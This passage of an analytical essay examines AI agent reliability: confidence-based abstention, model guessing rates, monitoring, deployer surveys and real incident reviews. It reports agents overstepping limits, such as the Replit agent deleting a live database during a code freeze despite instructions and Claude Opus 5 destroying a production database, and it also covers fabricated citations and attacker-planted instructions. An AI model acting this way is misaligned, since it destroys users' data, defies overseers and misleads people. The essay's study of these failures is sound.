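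Automatic checks cost money to build and run, and they reject some good work. They fail under shift if their authors didn't foresee the new conditions. In Karpathy's example of the app that matched customers by email address, a test that used the same address for both accounts would have passed.

### Abstention

A model that abstains hands a case to a person when it is likely to fail. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 invoices to accounts, gets 900 right, and gives each answer a confidence score. The company accepts answers that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to staff. At first, 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones score above the cut-off, so the company accepts 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

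Then the company buys a business whose invoices look different, and the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Now 82% of the right answers are above the cut-off, and so are 82% of the wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 invoices | Sent to staff | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Error rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 180 | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
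| Confidence stops separating them | 180 | 820 | 82 | 10% |
| Accuracy also falls to 80% | 180 | 820 | 164 | 20% |

After the shift, staff still handle 18% of the invoices, but the accepted ones are no more accurate than if the company had used no cut-off. A manager who tracked only the number of referrals would not notice the drop in accuracy. Two of the teams that Melissa Pan and colleagues interviewed guard against this by sending low-confidence cases to experts and checking a random sample of the high-confidence ones. In this example, a random check of 50 accepted invoices would find about five errors after the shift, compared with fewer than one before.

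Current agents' scores separate success from failure less well than the company's did at first. On the airline tasks in the Princeton study, GPT-5.5's successes scored higher than its failures 72% of the time. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off could accept about 66% of the successes and 34% of the failures. The error rate would fall from about 20% on all tasks to 12% on the accepted ones, and people would have to do the remaining 40% or so. A stricter cut-off would lower the error rate further but leave more tasks to people.

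#### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects. It measures both how accurately a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis uses the test to calculate a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined questions, among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

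This rate varies widely among models of similar overall ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall but puts its guessing rate at 59%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, the lowest of any model in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the firm's overall index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), yet GPT-6 Astra guessed about half the time. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart, but their guessing rates are 11% and 50%. The factual test is one of the nine tests in the index, so the contrast is not simply due to its omission.

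The published scores fit a simple rule, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That makes it possible to estimate what each model does with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Argon, at 48 points to 46. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, Argon scores about 29 points and Opus 5.5 about −90.

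A low guessing rate isn't enough either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, once had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. Rong Pan and colleagues argue that abstaining or calling in a person should count as a success when a model's reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. By that standard alone, a model that declined every hard question would look excellent, though people would have to do the work. Artificial Analysis' test also covers only factual questions, so Argon's result doesn't show that it would stop before issuing a doubtful refund.

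### Monitoring and updates

Because organisations can't foresee every shift, they also monitor models in use and correct what goes wrong. This catches failures that recur, but only after the first ones have done damage. If users report one failure in ten, the first report arrives, on average, with the tenth failure, however often failures happen. Monitoring therefore suits mistakes that are easy to reverse, but it comes too late to prevent ruinous ones.

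An update that fixes one failure may cause others. Teams write instructions and tests around the behaviour of a particular model, and Melissa Pan and colleagues found that these can stop working with a newer model. One team has to run old models alongside new ones for this reason. Monitoring works least well when conditions change faster than the results come in, as they could for the insurance agent.

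### What deployers and users report

Melissa Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, between July and October 2025, and analysed the answers about 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. About half of the agents serve the organisation's own employees. In the interviews, teams explained that mistakes do less harm inside the organisation and that an expert is usually close by. People check the output of 74% of the systems, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so sampling error alone could move the figure by 15 percentage points either way.

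When these developers named their top priority, 38% chose "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This is evidence that people who have already deployed agents worry more about making them work well than about the law. But the "core technical performance" category combines reliability, robustness and the ability to serve many users, so we can't tell how many respondents were worried about unusual inputs.

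The most common obstacle among the 20 teams interviewed was a lack of adequate tests. Seven teams had this problem and relied on experts to review the output while they built tests. Five had agents that made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and five had to limit what their agents did because of older software and existing security or compliance rules. Some teams had more than one of these problems.

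The study covers only organisations that deployed an agent, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. It would not include a company that gave up because of cost, law or poor performance. The results therefore tell us more about how deployers cope with unreliable models than about why other organisations have not deployed agents.

More recent examples look similar. At Duke Energy, according to Lorica, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help draft a credit memo, and staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

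Users have similar concerns. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. This category includes invented facts and citations, and complaints that the effort of checking the output outweighs the benefit of using AI. Each person could mention several worries, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

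Worrying about AI doesn't necessarily stop people from using it, though. All of the respondents already used Claude, and 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. People who avoid AI because they don't trust it could not have taken part. The classification also didn't separate failures on unusual questions from failures on ordinary ones.

#### Changes without human approval

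VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks businesses whether they let AI agents make changes to live software that have passed automatic tests but that no person has approved. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who said they already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

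The 56% consists of 32% who already allow some unreviewed changes, limited to specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who plan to. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the sampling error is about nine points either way. More importantly, each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group contained more people with the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share among those buyers also dropped, from 88% to 61%. It may be that no company changed its mind and more cautious ones happened to answer in August. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause.

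The same survey found that 61% of respondents who test agents or language-model features before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail customers in the past year. This is weaker evidence of distribution shift between testing and use than it may seem, because a company that releases many features is likely to see one of these failures even if each feature is quite safe. If each release had a 5% chance of such a failure, a company with 20 releases a year would have a 64% chance of at least one. Respondents were also not asked whether unusual requests, random variation or gaps in the tests were responsible.

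### Whether unusual inputs caused known incidents

According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the Replit agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions to make no changes. That instruction was common and clear. A code freeze might be unfamiliar to an agent trained mostly to make changes, but nothing in the registry's description suggests that it was. Denying the agent permission to alter the live database would have prevented the loss in either case.

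A year later, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking the live environment for a test one, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. This comes closer to a failure under shift, because the action would have been harmless in the setting the model expected. However, the request itself may have been ordinary, human engineers sometimes make the same mistake, and the agent had unrestricted permissions.

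Rong Pan and colleagues describe two incidents that involved advice and writing rather than actions. In the first, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which led to the case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Few passengers ask about those fares, so this incident fits the argument about rare requests best of the four, but the question was not difficult because the airline sets its own fares. In the second, a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court. Asking for references is routine. A model that abstained when it had no source would have avoided the error, and so would a reviewer who looked up the references.

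A larger collection supports the view that excessive permissions and mistaken targets cause much of the harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) classifies 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which happened in real use. Among the real-use incidents, 23 involved an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient, and 21 involved authority that nobody had checked. In ten, the agent went beyond its task, and in seven it broke an explicit rule. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

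Instructions planted by an attacker caused 82 of the 199 incidents (41%), more than any other cause. But they caused at most 11 of the 72 incidents in real use (15%), because the four causes above account for the other 61.

These categories don't show how often unusual inputs cause incidents. If an agent chose the wrong folder because the folder's name followed an unfamiliar pattern, the collection would still record a wrong target. The labellers worked from summaries of each report, and public reports seldom include the exact input. Incidents also become public because the damage was dramatic, so the collection over-represents agents with powerful permissions.

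### Reviewed assistants and unattended agents

The Princeton researchers noted that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the suggestions. Programmers can also run automatic tests, and they can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Only one of the 20 teams that Melissa Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore freely. It was a coding agent, and the team confined it to an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests.

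A programmer may accept most of a model's changes after reading them, while the company refuses to let the same model change its live software without review. The model's skill, price and robustness are identical in both cases. The reviewer mainly adds protection against failures, so fear of failures probably explains much of the company's refusal. A reviewer also provides someone to hold responsible, which an organisation might want even with a far better model.

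This comparison doesn't show which failures matter, because human review catches mistakes on unusual requests, random mistakes on ordinary ones, and work that was never good enough. To apply the relaxation test, VentureBeat would have to ask the 42% who expect to keep human approval whether they would drop it for a model that handled unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. Melissa Pan and colleagues suggest that some would keep it, because having people in the loop may be a lasting design principle rather than just a temporary fix.

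The value of dropping review also depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a model gets a 30-minute task wrong 10% of the time, and a person redoes the failures. If checking takes five minutes, the reviewed model saves an average of 22 minutes per task, and a model that needed no review would save only eight more. If checking takes 25 minutes, the reviewed model saves two minutes, and one that needed no review would save another 28. Unreliability therefore holds deployment back most in work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.
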